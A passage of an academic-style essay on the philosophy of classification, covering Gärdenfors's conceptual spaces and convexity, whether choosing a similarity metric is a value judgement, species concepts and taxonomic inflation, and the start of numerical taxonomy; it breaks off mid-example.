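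### The convexity criterion

A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. A disc is convex and a crescent isn't. Gärdenfors's criterion is that a natural concept is a convex region. It implies that if speakers of a language call two shades "green", they will also call every shade between them "green".

The criterion excludes "grue". In a space of colour and time, "grue" covers the green region up to time t and then jumps to the blue region. A speaker of Goodman's language of "grue" and "bleen" could reply that "green" jumps in a space built from those two concepts. Gärdenfors answers that evolution has fitted our dimensions to our surroundings. That is a good reason to use ordinary colour space when studying people, but it comes from biology rather than from the geometry.

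His argument for convexity draws on how people learn. Someone who sorts things by prototype has to remember only one point for each concept, and can estimate that point from a few examples. If they measure distance in a straight line, the resulting regions are convex, because the boundary between any two prototypes is straight and a region formed only by such cuts can't have a dent.

The linguist Gerhard Jäger reached the same result by modelling communication as a game. One player sees a colour and sends one of a few words. The other player guesses the colour, and the closer the guess, the more both of them gain. As the players repeat what has worked, they end up using each word for the colours closest to the guess it prompts.

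There is also direct evidence for convexity. Jäger found that colour words in many languages cover convex regions, with negligible exceptions. When phoneticians plot American vowels by two of their main frequencies, each vowel occupies a convex region. Igor Douven showed people vessels of different heights and widths and asked which were vases and which were bowls. Nearly all their answers fitted convex regions.

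### Hernández-Conde's objections

In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (2016), Hernández-Conde argues that learners could have all these benefits without convexity. Sorting by prototype guarantees only that everything between a member and its prototype is also a member. A five-pointed star with the prototype at its centre meets that condition, but it isn't convex, because a line from one tip to the next leaves the star. Learners could remember a single point and learn from few examples just as easily with regions of this shape.

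He also points out that convexity depends on the metric. Suppose the prototypes of concepts A and B are at (0, 0) and (8, 4), and we measure distance with the city-block formula.

| Position of item | Distance to A | Distance to B | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 7 | A |
| (3, 4) | 7 | 5 | B |
| (1, 8) | 9 | 11 | A |

The item at (3, 4) belongs to B but is halfway between the other two, which belong to A, so A's region isn't convex. By the straight-line formula, all three items would lie on the boundary.

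The two formulas differ only in the value of a power, p. To calculate a distance, we raise the difference on each dimension to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root, with p = 1 for the city-block formula and p = 2 for the straight-line formula. Hernández-Conde cites an experiment by Handel and Imai in which p = 1.7 fitted people's groupings best, even for dimensions that people perceive together, and he shows that regions can have dents at that value. Jäger's model doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes the straight-line formula.

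Even that formula may not be enough. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and only a few foxes may be quicker to call a doubtful animal a dog. Hernández-Conde suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples the person has seen. After a hundred dogs and two foxes, the multipliers are 1.01 and 1.5. An animal 3 units from the typical dog and 2.5 from the typical fox counts as a dog, because 3.03 is less than 3.75. With only these two concepts, the fox region is a disc and the dog region is everything around it, so the dog region has a hole and is not convex. Weighting a dimension, as in the tomato example, only stretches the space, so convex regions stay convex.

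His other examples concern particular concepts. Swans are white or black, but never a colour in between. Apples are red or green, with orange in between, and an apple's outline has a dent at the stalk.

In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors replies that most of these objections show only that convexity could fail. He meant convexity as a prediction, not a requirement, and it would have no content if nothing could refute it. He knows of no psychological data that support the rule about dogs and foxes. He considers the dent in an apple irrelevant, because the claim is that any shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape. He also argues that colour doesn't help to determine what a swan is, since people would call a yellow bird a swan if it were like one in every other way.

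This is a fair defence of convexity as a hypothesis about human concepts. The hypothesis has done well for colours but is weaker elsewhere. Gärdenfors admits that nobody can directly test the prediction about shapes until someone specifies the dimensions of shape. His answer about swans needs a way to tell which domains determine a concept. Without one, a defender could set aside any domain in which a concept wasn't convex. And if convexity is a prediction about the concepts people have, it doesn't follow that a taxonomist ought to prefer convex ones, as she might have hoped.

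### Natural concepts as good design

Convexity also lets in too much. A random round patch of colour space, half in green and half in blue, is convex, but no language needs a word for it. In 2020 Douven and Gärdenfors, in *What Are Natural Concepts?*, proposed a stricter test. They call a concept natural if it has, or could plausibly have, a role in human thinking, and they argue that such concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. A good design meets five criteria:

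- Parsimony: the concepts don't overload memory.
- Informativeness: together they cover the domain well and roughly evenly.
- Representation: each concept can have a prototype that is a good example of everything under it.
- Contrast: the prototypes of different concepts are easy to tell apart.
- Learnability: a learner can acquire the concepts, ideally from a few examples.

Parsimony favours using few concepts, which conflicts with informativeness because fewer concepts preserve less detail. Suppose six items lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. To score a set of concepts, we add up the distance from each item to its concept's prototype, as a measure of lost detail, and add a penalty c for each concept that someone has to remember.

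| Number of concepts | Lost detail | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 + c |
| 2 | 4 | 4 + 2c |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + 3c |
| 6 | 0 | 6c |

Two concepts, one for each cluster, are best when c, the penalty on memory, is between 1 and 14. If c is lower, every item should have its own concept, and if it is higher, one concept should cover everything. Rosch found a similar middle level in ordinary language. "Dog" is more useful than "animal", whose members have little in common, or "dachshund", whose members differ little from other dogs.

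"Well designed" is an engineering standard here. An engineer can work out the cheapest bridge that will carry a given load without deciding whether the bridge should be built. Similarly, once we know how much memory use and mistakes burden a creature, which concepts serve it best is a matter of fact. The example also shows that people can disagree considerably about the size of these burdens and still arrive at the same concepts. Gärdenfors (2024), in *Natural Concepts and the Economics of Cognition and Communication*, accordingly judges his criteria by how well they support human reasoning and communication.

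The table treats every unit of lost detail as equally bad, but a forager who confuses a poisonous mushroom with an edible one loses far more than one who confuses two edible ones. For a single forager, those losses are facts about her needs, so the standard is still an engineering one. The standard involves a value judgement when one system of concepts has to serve people whose mistakes harm them differently, because someone has to decide how much each person's losses count.

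### Concepts that span several domains

Most of the evidence for both proposals comes from single domains, especially colour. But the most familiar natural concepts, such as "dog", "apple" and "car", combine many domains, and children learn them earlier than colour words. Convexity is harder to defend for these concepts. Bechberger and Kühnberger consider "child" in a space of age and height. They use the city-block formula because people perceive age and height separately. In a city-block space, the only convex regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so a box that includes small toddlers and tall twelve-year-olds must also include toddlers as tall as twelve-year-olds. They would rather give up convexity than lose the link between age and height.

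Correlations of this kind offer a better criterion for such concepts. Animals with the shape of a dog usually bark and rarely chirp, so someone who recognises the shape can predict the sound. If we placed everything that exists in the space, some parts would be crowded and others almost empty. A natural concept covers a crowded part, and its edges run through the emptier parts.

A concept also needs characteristic features, which almost all its members have and almost nothing else has. A ripe strawberry's shape is characteristic, but its colour isn't, because many other things are red. Such features don't have to be natural concepts themselves. "Any bright colour except green" would be an odd colour concept, but it helps to tell a blossom from the rest of the plant. However, a feature shouldn't depend on the date of observation, as "grue" does.

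These criteria depend more on the world than convexity does, because a person can be wrong about which features go together. But like Boyd's clusters, they can group the dolphin with either the cow or the tuna, so they don't determine a single set of concepts.

### Economy for a mind or structure in the world

Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) argue in *Conceptual spaces* that Gärdenfors's criteria describe "cognitive sparseness" rather than naturalness. Roughly, a concept is cognitively sparse if it is economical for the mind that uses it. Philosophers such as Lewis use "natural" for divisions in the world, and an economical concept may not match one. The concept of a hobbit can be compact, memorable and easy to learn although there are no hobbits, so the criteria can't separate real kinds from fictional ones.

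Gärdenfors again offers an evolutionary defence, arguing that people whose concepts fitted the world badly would have died out. Scholz and Vosgerau think this shows only that the concepts work. Their objection is reasonable, because people can survive with concepts that fit the world badly if the resulting mistakes are harmless.

They also discuss a worry Gärdenfors raised in 1990, that people might choose whichever space makes their favourite properties count as natural. Optimal design narrows the choice but may not reduce it to one option, since rotating one optimal division of a space may produce another. Douven replies that only a tiny share of the possible divisions are optimal.

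Scholz and Vosgerau prefer "ecological empiricism", the view that natural concepts are those people discover by interacting with the real world. Scholz (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, looks to scientific practice for this kind of objectivity. Chemists dropped the concept of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, because it failed in experiments, not because it was hard to learn. A taxonomist of substances should therefore care more about experiments than about cognitive economy, while someone arranging a supermarket may reasonably do the opposite.

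### Weights as a perspective

Kaipainen and Hautamäki (2015) hold in *A Perspectivist Approach to Conceptual Spaces* that no concept exists without a perspective. They start with a large space that contains every dimension people currently use to describe a subject. A perspective is a list of weights, one for each dimension, that express an observer's interest or attention on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying the weights produces a smaller space that a person can grasp, and concepts form in this space.

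Their example scores seven creatures from 0 to 1 on five dimensions. These are the scores for three of them.

| | Legs | Hairiness | Weight | Intelligence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Gorilla | 0.5 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| Elephant | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.889 | 0 |

If every dimension has a weight of 1, the city-block distance from the human is 1.23 to the gorilla and 1.42 to the elephant. If legs have a weight of 0, the distance to the gorilla stays at 1.23, but the distance to the elephant falls to 0.92, so the human is now more like the elephant than the gorilla.

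Weighting every dimension equally doesn't avoid the problem. Kaipainen and Hautamäki argue that even data that look neutral involve a perspective, because someone chose the dimensions, the scales and the metric. The elephant scores 1 for body weight because it is the heaviest animal on the list. Adding a blue whale would bring the other animals' scores closer together, so differences in body weight among them would count for less.

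They think Gärdenfors treats dimensions as more absolute than they are, and they don't expect different perspectives to converge on a true one. Instead, they think people learn more about a subject by moving between perspectives. Scholz similarly says that many spaces can accurately represent a person's knowledge, just as many maps can accurately represent a landscape.

This account of how weights work is convincing, but it doesn't make every perspective equally good, just as some maps of a landscape are worse than others. A perspective also doesn't have to be moral or political, since the zoologist's reason for weighting milk is neither.

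### How researchers build a space

*Cheaper Spaces* (Moullec and Douven, 2024) describes the usual procedure for building a conceptual space. Researchers first make a map from people's similarity ratings, most often by multidimensional scaling. They then locate the prototypes on the map and draw the Voronoi boundaries. They have built spaces in this general way for colours, faces, scents, pain and much else.

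Rating every pair is a lot of work when there are many items, since ten items make 45 pairs but a hundred make 4,950. It is quicker to have people arrange the items on a surface with similar ones close together, although a flat surface allows only two dimensions. Other researchers train neural networks on existing ratings to predict where new items belong, but Moullec and Douven say that this still takes a lot of resources and doesn't work for items very different from the original ones.

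They propose using existing semantic vector spaces. A computer builds such a space from a very large collection of text and positions each word by the words that tend to occur near it. Moullec and Douven found that some of these spaces approximate human similarity judgements quickly and at low cost.

Any map of similarity ratings requires decisions, such as which items to include and which metric to use. Someone building a conceptual space also has to choose the prototypes. Some researchers skip the ratings and combine dimensions they have picked in advance, such as age and height.

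A ready-made vector space removes the need to recruit raters for each new project, but it already reflects other people's decisions, including which texts to collect. Only some of these spaces match human judgements, and the builder needs human ratings to tell which ones do. She therefore still has to decide whose ratings to use.

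## The argument that choosing a metric is a value judgement

None of the methods described so far removed the need for someone to decide something, such as whose ratings to use or how much milk should count. Some philosophers of science conclude that a similarity measure always rests on a judgement about what matters. We can set out their argument in five steps:

1. A measure that ranks some pairs as more alike than others needs unequal weights, as the ugly duckling theorem shows for shared properties.
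2. The facts don't determine the weights.
3. A purpose does. Someone who wants to predict what a net will catch has a reason to give living in water a high weight.
4. Choosing one purpose over another is an evaluative choice.
5. So the measure carries a normative commitment.

Followers of Lewis reject step 2 because they think some properties are objectively more natural than others. People who take their weights from similarity ratings also reject it, because they think facts about human minds are enough to set them. Step 3 is weaker than it looks, since several measures can serve one purpose equally well. Defenders of value-free science reply to step 4 that a purpose can be purely epistemic. The philosopher Ernest Nagel would have resisted step 5 by saying that a scientist can report how well a measure serves a purpose without endorsing the purpose.

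Whether step 4 is true depends on what makes a choice a value judgement. In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) calls a choice value-laden if the evidence doesn't require it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit isn't value-laden, because it has no morally significant consequences. Neither is measuring global temperature with instruments instead of opinion polls, because the evidence clearly favours instruments. By this test, the zoologist who weights milk heavily to predict well makes no value judgement, but the legislator who uses the same weight to protect nursing animals does. So the argument applies to many measures but not all.

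The argument is mainly directed against the value-free ideal. In Dressel's version of the ideal, scientists should avoid significant non-epistemic value judgements as far as possible when they make genuinely scientific choices, but values may influence which topics they study. Brown writes in *For Values in Science* that nearly all philosophers who specialise in the subject think the ideal is untenable, although defences of it still appear regularly.

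### Ludwig on tigers and sturgeons

Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, starts by asking how many tiger species the San Diego Zoo has if it keeps Bengal tigers and Sumatran tigers. On the biological species concept, populations belong to one species if they can produce fertile offspring together, so the answer is one. On the phylogenetic species concept, a species is the smallest group with a shared ancestry that biologists can tell apart from others, so the answer is two. Ludwig calls the decision between such concepts an ontological choice because it determines which kinds of thing a scientist recognises.

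His argument has three premises:

- The truth of many scientific statements depends on ontological choices.
- Ontological choices often depend on non-epistemic values.
- If the truth of scientific statements depends on non-epistemic values, we should reject the value-free ideal.

Someone who believes there is exactly one correct way to divide up living things will deny the first premise. Ludwig replies that philosophers who believe in a single correct division usually claim it only for the fundamental sciences. He doesn't need to claim that all divisions are arbitrary, because two species concepts can each pick out a real cluster of properties.

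He supports the second premise in two ways. First, values can shape what scientists want to explain. The biological species concept allowed biologists to separate two kinds of *Anopheles* mosquito that look alike, which helped explain where malaria occurred in Europe. Biologists consider this a great success for the concept partly because people care about malaria. Second, values can affect the choice directly. The Alabama sturgeon is a critically endangered fish found only in a small part of the lower Alabama River. Recognising it as a separate species would bring legal protection, which an industrial group along the river opposed. The dispute over its status lasted until a lawsuit in 2000 led to protection.

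The sturgeon example shows only that people with interests fight over classifications, not that their interests ought to count. Ludwig's better argument for counting them is that epistemic values usually take priority in science because they help scientists reach the truth. If two classifications both describe real divisions, neither is truer than the other, so this reason for putting epistemic values first no longer applies.

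A gap remains between the second premise and the conclusion. "The zoo has two tiger species" changes from false to true when we switch species concepts because the sentence then means something different. A biologist's values influence which question she asks about the tigers, but once she says which concept she is using, the answer depends on the tigers and not on her values. Ludwig anticipates this reply, and his answer comes after some further cases.

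### Conix and the splitting of species

Conix (2017) begins *Radical Pluralism, Ontological Underdetermination, and the Role of Values in Species Classification* with a 2007 editorial in *The Economist* that accused taxonomists of raising groups of animals to the rank of species to help conservation. Several taxonomists objected, and two of them wrote that "our objectivity should not be questioned".

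The number of recognised species has grown quickly. Lemurs went from 36 species to more than a hundred in twenty-five years, and one revision increased the number of bovids, the family that includes cattle and antelopes, from 143 to 279. Critics call this taxonomic inflation and say that much of the increase comes from replacing the biological species concept with the phylogenetic one, which divides existing species into smaller groups. Some taxonomists reply that the newer concept is better. Others point out that in some groups, such as amphibians, most of the new species are real discoveries from little-explored tropical regions.

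Conix thinks that many classifications are equally faithful to the facts, because taxonomists can apply each species concept using many methods. He considers three ways to avoid the conclusion that taxonomists need values to choose between these classifications.

One option is to accept every faithful classification. Conix replies that this would make taxonomy unmanageable. Biologists would need a separate list for every concept and every way of applying it, and there would be no single list on which to base conservation laws. Another option is to choose by epistemic standards, but he argues that standards for reaching the truth can't be used to choose between classifications that are all true. However, simplicity is also an epistemic standard, and one true classification can be simpler than another. Conix could answer that epistemic standards conflict, so someone must still decide how much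 each matters.

The last way is to let practical factors decide, such as which software a taxonomist has. Conix replies that practical factors usually involve costs, which bring in social values. He adds that even if taxonomists do choose this way, it doesn't follow that they should.

Conix later tested part of the accusation made in *The Economist*. For *Taxonomic disagreement about ranks in gray-area taxa* (2023), Conix, Cuypers and colleagues sent taxonomists three short abstracts, each proposing a fictional new species: a plant, a frog and a flatworm. They wrote different versions of each abstract and asked whether the taxonomists agreed that the group was a species. Some taxonomists read that the plant was threatened, some that it was abundant, and some read nothing about its status.

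If conservation values influenced these decisions, more people should have accepted the threatened plant as a species. In the main sample of 389 taxonomists, the estimated difference was 0.3 percentage points, with an 80% probability that it lay between −6.1 and 5.7. The type of evidence mattered much more. Taxonomists were considerably more willing to recognise the frog when the abstract included mitochondrial DNA differences than when it only described the frog's body. On average, about 28% of those who read the same abstract disagreed with the majority.

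The result counts against the claim that taxonomists routinely adjust their classifications to help conservation. It isn't conclusive, because people agreed more about the plant than about the other two species, and the plant may have been too easy a case for values to make a difference. In a larger sample, taxonomists in low-income countries did seem to favour the threatened plant, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and Conix and colleagues advise caution.

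The study also leaves open whether taxonomists *should* consider conservation. Lara Kristina Sabatier of the University of Copenhagen proposes to do so openly, by dividing up species in the way that gives researchers the best chance of saving them, according to the university's article *PhD fellow*.

### The cut-off and the cost of mistakes

Values may also enter when someone decides how alike two things must be to count as the same kind. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide how strong the evidence has to be before they accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Heather Douglas later developed this into the argument from inductive risk.

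Suppose a biologist studies fish from two rivers and thinks there is a probability p that they are separate species by some stated standard. Let L be the cost of lumping them together if they are in fact separate, and S the cost of splitting them if they aren't. Splitting has the lower expected cost when

p × L > (1 − p) × S, which means p > S / (S + L)

Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.6 that a population of fish is a separate species. A conservationist who thinks losing an unrecognised species is nine times as bad as protecting a population needlessly will classify the fish as a separate species if the probability is above 0.1. A dam builder who thinks needless protection is four times as bad as failing to recognise a species will do so only if it is above 0.8. They will therefore classify the fish differently although they agree on the evidence.

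*Embracing Conflict* notes the philosopher Gregor Betz's reply that scientists can reduce this problem by hedging their claims. The biologist could report that p is 0.6 and leave the decision to someone else. This is a good reply when the decision-maker can work with a probability.

Giving a probability is less helpful when the problem isn't uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the genomes of two populations differ by exactly 2%. No further evidence could reveal whether 2% is enough to make them two species, so it would make no sense to say they are probably separate. According to *Delineating species in the speciation continuum*, specialists seem to agree that any dividing line is arbitrary because populations separate gradually. But ecologists need to count species, and the public needs names for them. A biologist can publish the 2% figure and let each user choose a cut-off. A law that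 protects species, however, needs one cut-off for everyone, and the consequences of each possible cut-off are the obvious basis for choosing one.

Those consequences may be purely epistemic. Biologists used the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis* as a model organism before they discovered that it was two species whose genomes differ by about 15%. Treating them as one species can spoil an experiment, so biologists have a reason to split them that is unrelated to conservation or politics. The cut-off therefore depends on the consequences of mistakes, and whether it depends on non-epistemic values varies with the kind of consequence.

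### Concepts designed for justice

The American philosopher Sally Haslanger makes the purpose openly moral. In 2000 she proposed that, besides asking what people mean by "woman" or what the word refers to, we can ask what concept would best help us fight injustice. On her definition, a person is a woman if others subordinate her economically, legally or in some other way because of real or imagined bodily features that they take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. She defines races similarly, by the social positions of their members.

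Haslanger's definition of gender implies which respects should count towards similarity, though she doesn't offer a numerical measure. Under this definition, two people are alike in gender if they have similar positions in a gender hierarchy. Anatomy matters only through the way others respond to it, so someone who compared chromosomes would not be measuring similarity in gender.

Haslanger's definition has the surprising result that a woman whom nobody subordinates doesn't count as a woman. Haslanger accepts this because she wants the concept to identify an injustice that people could end. The philosopher Katharine Jenkins objects that the definition also excludes trans women whom others don't perceive as female, and that a concept meant to serve justice shouldn't do that. Her objection is moral, as we would expect when the concept has a moral purpose.

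Other critics object to starting from ethics at all. One, in Daily Nous' *On Social Metaphysics*, compares the approach to proving that we have free will from the fact that we are morally responsible. That would be a good objection to someone who inferred that a thing exists because it would be useful or good, but Haslanger doesn't need that inference. Whether people subordinate others because of their perceived sex is an empirical question, and her moral views only give her a reason to want a word for it.

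### "This measure best predicts X"

Haslanger's case is therefore compatible with the main reply to the whole argument, which is that someone's interest in a target X may express their values, but "this measure best predicts X" is a factual claim. According to Ohnesorge, Nagel thought scientists could avoid value judgements by making their claims conditional on a standard definition and procedure. Policy makers may judge the standard on ethical grounds, while scientists only estimate how closely things meet it.

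To illustrate the reply, suppose we predict the dolphin's features by copying those of its nearest neighbour. That neighbour is the tuna if living in water has more weight than producing milk, and the cow if producing milk has more.

| Question about the dolphin | Copied from the tuna | Copied from the cow | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have fins? | yes | no | yes |
| Is its body streamlined? | yes | no | yes |
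| Do tuna nets catch it? | yes | no | yes |
| Does it have lungs? | no | yes | yes |
| Does it bear live young? | no | yes | yes |
| Does its heart have four chambers? | no | yes | yes |

A fisherman who cares about the first three questions should give water a high weight, and a vet who cares about the last three should give milk a high weight. Each can check that the other's weights are right for the other's questions. But each weighting gets three of the six questions right, so if we want to answer all six, someone has to break the tie by adding questions or deciding which of these matter most. "Predict as much as possible" therefore isn't a neutral purpose until we have said how much each prediction counts.

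Ludwig accepts that scientists can often state their results conditionally. A biologist can say that the zoo has one tiger species under one species concept and two under the other. He denies that they can do this for every choice, because there are too many possible definitions to list and each definition contains further words that need defining.

His better point is that scientists have to make some choices before they collect data. To measure how common domestic violence is, researchers must first decide what to ask about. Critics of earlier research say that it based its definition of domestic violence mainly on the experience of white women, and so missed much of what happened to African American women. Stating the old definition carefully wouldn't fix this, because nobody can recalculate the results under a broader definition if the researchers never asked the relevant questions.

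Nagel's reply still holds despite this point, but more narrowly. A claim about how common domestic violence is under a stated definition can still be true whatever anyone's values are. But making the claim conditional on a definition doesn't make the choice of definition harmless, because that choice limits what anyone can learn from the data.

### When the target is itself a value

The reply is weaker when X is something like health or well-being. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis such as "long commutes reduce well-being" a mixed claim. It is an empirical claim about causes, but researchers can't define "well-being" without assuming something about what is good for people.

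Suppose three people have scores from 0 to 10 for mood and physical health.

| | Mood | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 3 |
| Bill | 3 | 8 |
| Cora | 8 | 8 |

Bill's life is more like Cora's than Ann's is if health has the higher weight, but Ann's is more like Cora's if mood does. We can't choose the weights by testing which ones best predict well-being, because to check the predictions we would already have to know how much mood and health contribute to it. Fitting the weights to people's reports of how satisfied they are with their lives assumes that satisfaction is what makes a life go well. Many people would deny that about someone who is satisfied because they have learned to expect very little.

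A follower of Nagel can replace "well-being" with "score on this questionnaire". The claim that a measure predicts the score is then purely factual. The same method works for health. Nagel observed that a physiologist can tell from an animal's blood that it is anaemic without judging whether anaemia is bad. A doctor can similarly fit a measure to the risk of dying within ten years. But a doctor who treats patients with the same risk as equally ill has given pain a weight of zero. The research is still factual, but anyone who uses it to make decisions about health or well-being has to judge whether the substitute is a good one.

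Measuring biodiversity raises a similar problem. In a philosophy thesis, D. M. Davis (2024) argues that choosing a measure requires a judgement about which biological differences are most valuable. One reserve might contain ten closely related beetles, and another a lungfish, a frog and an owl. The first has more species, but the second's are more distantly related. Biologists could measure both quantities exactly and still not know which reserve is more worth saving.

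Alexandrova thinks research on mixed claims can still be objective in a procedural sense if researchers test their value assumptions publicly. Her example is "What matters to you?", a poll by the UK's Office for National Statistics in which citizens judged different measures of well-being.

### Whether dolphins may be called fish

In 2014, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that people draw category boundaries to suit their purposes. He discusses the ancient Hebrew word *dag*, which covered whales as well as fish, and imagines a modern biologist trying to correct King Solomon's use of it. Solomon's officials have good reason to group whales with fish because they have to manage fishing. In Alexander's view, there are facts about whether a whale has fins or tiny hairs, but no further fact about whether it is a fish. He used the example to defend classifying transgender people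 by the gender they identify with, on the grounds that this prevents suffering.

Zack Davis (2019) replies to a view of this kind in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*. Both writers belong to an online community that often pictures categories as Yudkowsky (2008) does in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*. Thingspace is like a conceptual space, but it has a dimension for every property a thing can have, whether or not anyone perceives it. A robin's position includes its DNA, mass, volume and colour. Heavier robins are usually bigger, so robins lie roughly along a line in the dimensions of mass and volume. Robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters near one another, with penguins and ostriches farther out. On this picture, a word like "bird" points to a cluster that was already there, and a few exceptions to its definition don't matter.

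These clusters depend on a choice of distance as well as on the world. Yudkowsky places the birds using a distance that matches human judgements of similarity as closely as possible. Without some such choice, the points have coordinates but no distances, so nobody can say which are close together.

Davis accepts that dolphins belong to two clusters and illustrates this by describing each animal with four numbers. The dolphin is at (1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2), a typical water animal at (1, 2, 2, 1) and a typical mammal at (8, 9, 9, 10). The dolphin is close to the water animal on the first two dimensions and close to the mammal on the last two. With equal weights on all four dimensions, the dolphin's straight-line distance is about 11.6 to the water animal and 9.8 to the mammal. But if the first two dimensions have a weight of 1.5, the dolphin becomes closer to the water animal. Adding dimensions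 therefore doesn't make the weights unnecessary.

Davis concedes that values can determine which dimensions people attend to, and that the sailors' category wasn't a mistake for their purposes, because someone who hears that dolphins live in water can correctly predict that they have fins. But he insists that the clusters in the chosen dimensions depend on the world. In his comparison, a political map can leave out all mountains, but a map of mountains shouldn't leave out Everest because the mapmaker's sister died there.

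Ignoring a real cluster leads to worse predictions, as Davis shows with another example. Objects called Foos cluster around (1, 2, 3), and other objects cluster around (2, 4, 6). Suppose the two groups are the same size and someone starts calling both "Foos". If he sees an object whose first number is 2 and uses only the fact that it is a Foo, he should predict the averages for the other two numbers, 3 and 4.5. The right answers are 4 and 6. He can get them right only by keeping track of the two groups separately, whatever he calls them.

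Davis applies the same reasoning to kindness. Suppose two thirds of jobs have low pay and a low-status title, and one third have high pay and a high-status title. Anyone who reads a job's title then knows its pay, which gives them about 0.92 bits of information. If employers try to please their staff by giving half of the low-paid workers a high-status title, the title carries only about 0.25 bits about pay. The new titles make some people happier, but they make titles less useful to everyone who relied on them to learn about jobs.

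Alexander and Davis agree more than their tone suggests. Alexander accepts that the dolphin's individual features don't depend on us, while Davis concedes that our interests help determine which features we compare. Davis's position is more precise because it explains how one category can be worse than another even for a given purpose. But like Wentworth, he needs the features to be weighted before the world can determine the clusters, so he leaves more of the choice to values than he says.

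They still disagree about purposes other than prediction. Davis thinks that redrawing a boundary to suit someone's feelings or interests makes language less informative, and he suspects that it hides unpleasant facts. Listeners can be misled this way when they rely on the old meaning, as with the job titles, but the danger is much smaller when everyone knows about the change. In 2022 a California court ruled that bumblebees could receive legal protection as fish, because the state's wildlife code defines "fish" to include invertebrates. Nobody who reads that definition will infer that bees have the other features of fish. Davis shows that redrawing a boundary in this way loses information, and people can reasonably decide to accept that loss.

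### Transparency, stakeholders or neither

If values influence a measure, its designer can at least state them. Conix and colleagues recommend that taxonomists explain how they reached each decision and consider registering their criteria in advance. This is worth doing because current practice varies so much. *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List* surveyed the expert groups that assess species for the main international list of threatened species. In some groups, one expert decided which species to recognise, while others used committees or accepted decisions made elsewhere.

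A reader who knows the weights can replace them and recalculate the distances. But publishing the weights doesn't supply data on respects that nobody recorded, as with domestic violence, and it doesn't help people who are subject to a measure they dislike. Many philosophers therefore want designers to use the values of stakeholders, the people a measure affects, but they disagree about how to do this. Alexandrova's poll consults citizens indirectly. In a later project, she and Mark Fabian had the staff and beneficiaries of a British charity help define well-being and choose the questions. Andrew Schroeder prefers the values of the democratic public as a whole because he fears that measures tailored to particular groups would damage trust in science.

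Ohnesorge thinks that they all overlook how hard it is to create a successful measure, by which he means one whose numbers scientists can justifiably add and subtract, as they can with degrees Celsius. They assume that scientists could build such a measure in several ways and can therefore pick the one that fits people's values. He argues that the attempt to build one may leave no room for anyone's preferences.

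His example is the size of earthquakes. The early Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels of intensity, and signs such as "general panic" marked particular levels. It recorded what people cared about, and citizens contributed reports from their own towns. The resulting maps showed where future earthquakes were likely to do damage. But nothing showed that the step from level 3 to 5 was the same size as that from 5 to 7, and the different signs didn't always rise together.

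In 1935 Charles Richter introduced a scale that gives each earthquake a single number:

M = log₁₀(A / A₀(d))

Here A is the largest wave on a seismograph at distance d from the epicentre, and A₀(d) is the wave that a standard shock would produce at that distance. A wave ten times as large adds one to the magnitude. Seismologists later moved to a scale based on the earthquake's moment, which is the area of the fault that slipped times how far it slipped times the rigidity of the rock. This finally gave the differences between numbers a clear physical meaning. But one number for the whole earthquake can't show which towns are most at risk, so seismologists had to revive intensity scales this century.

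Ohnesorge concludes that those who want successful quantities can't also insist that every choice align with stakeholders' values. He still thinks measures need political legitimacy, and he hopes for a standard that gives researchers freedom while they build a measure but requires the measure to serve people's interests in the longer run.

One case can't show how often the conflict occurs, as Ohnesorge partly recognises when he says that the assumption is "at least sometimes" false. The return of intensity scales also suggests a compromise. Seismologists now have one measure for the physics of an earthquake and another for its danger, so the public's values can determine which one a building code uses without changing how either works.

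The difficulty is also less serious for some similarity measures than others. The weighted city-block distance adds up differences, so it makes sense only if a difference of one point means the same thing everywhere on each scale. A taxonomist who uses it has to meet something close to Ohnesorge's standard for every respect she includes. Someone who just wants to know which of two animals is more like a dolphin often needs only a ranking, and can ask stakeholders which respects matter without first producing a successful quantity.

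## Attempts to build taxonomies free of values

Some scientists have tried to remove judgement from classification by fixing a procedure in advance, so that anyone who applies it to the same things gets the same groups. Their projects test the argument that someone always has to decide what matters. Each project had to deal with the five choices described at the start: the items, the respects, the weights, the formula and the cut-off.

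### Equal weights for every character

In the 1950s most taxonomists learned their methods from experts on a particular group of organisms. The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson listed the eight steps they followed, from selecting specimens to naming groups, but added that they often skipped ahead or went back. Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, recounts how five researchers in three separate groups published a very different approach within thirteen months in 1957 and 1958.

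The British microbiologist Peter Sneath wanted to know how many species there were in a little-known group of bacteria, but he couldn't work out how much weight to give each of their attributes. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Sneath (1986) recalls concluding on a London bus that every attribute should have the same weight, because an attribute only seems important when it goes together with many others.

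The dolphin example shows why this is plausible. The zoologist weighted milk heavily because it was a proxy for lungs, hair and warm blood. If she records those features as well, she no longer needs to give milk extra weight.

Sneath joined forces with Robert Sokal, who had been working on the classification of bees in Kansas, and in 1963 they published *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy*. Their method has five steps:

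1. Choose the organisms.
2. Record as many characters as possible, leaving out only those that follow logically from others.
3. Give every character the same weight.
4. Calculate the overall similarity of each pair.
5. Group the most similar organisms first, then join those groups into larger ones.

Taxonomists were to finish all this before they considered evolution. Sneath described the results as "objective groupings".

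### Whether shared absences count

The fourth step needs a formula. Suppose a taxonomist scores three organisms on eight characters, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

- A = 11000000
- B = 00000000
- C = 11111000

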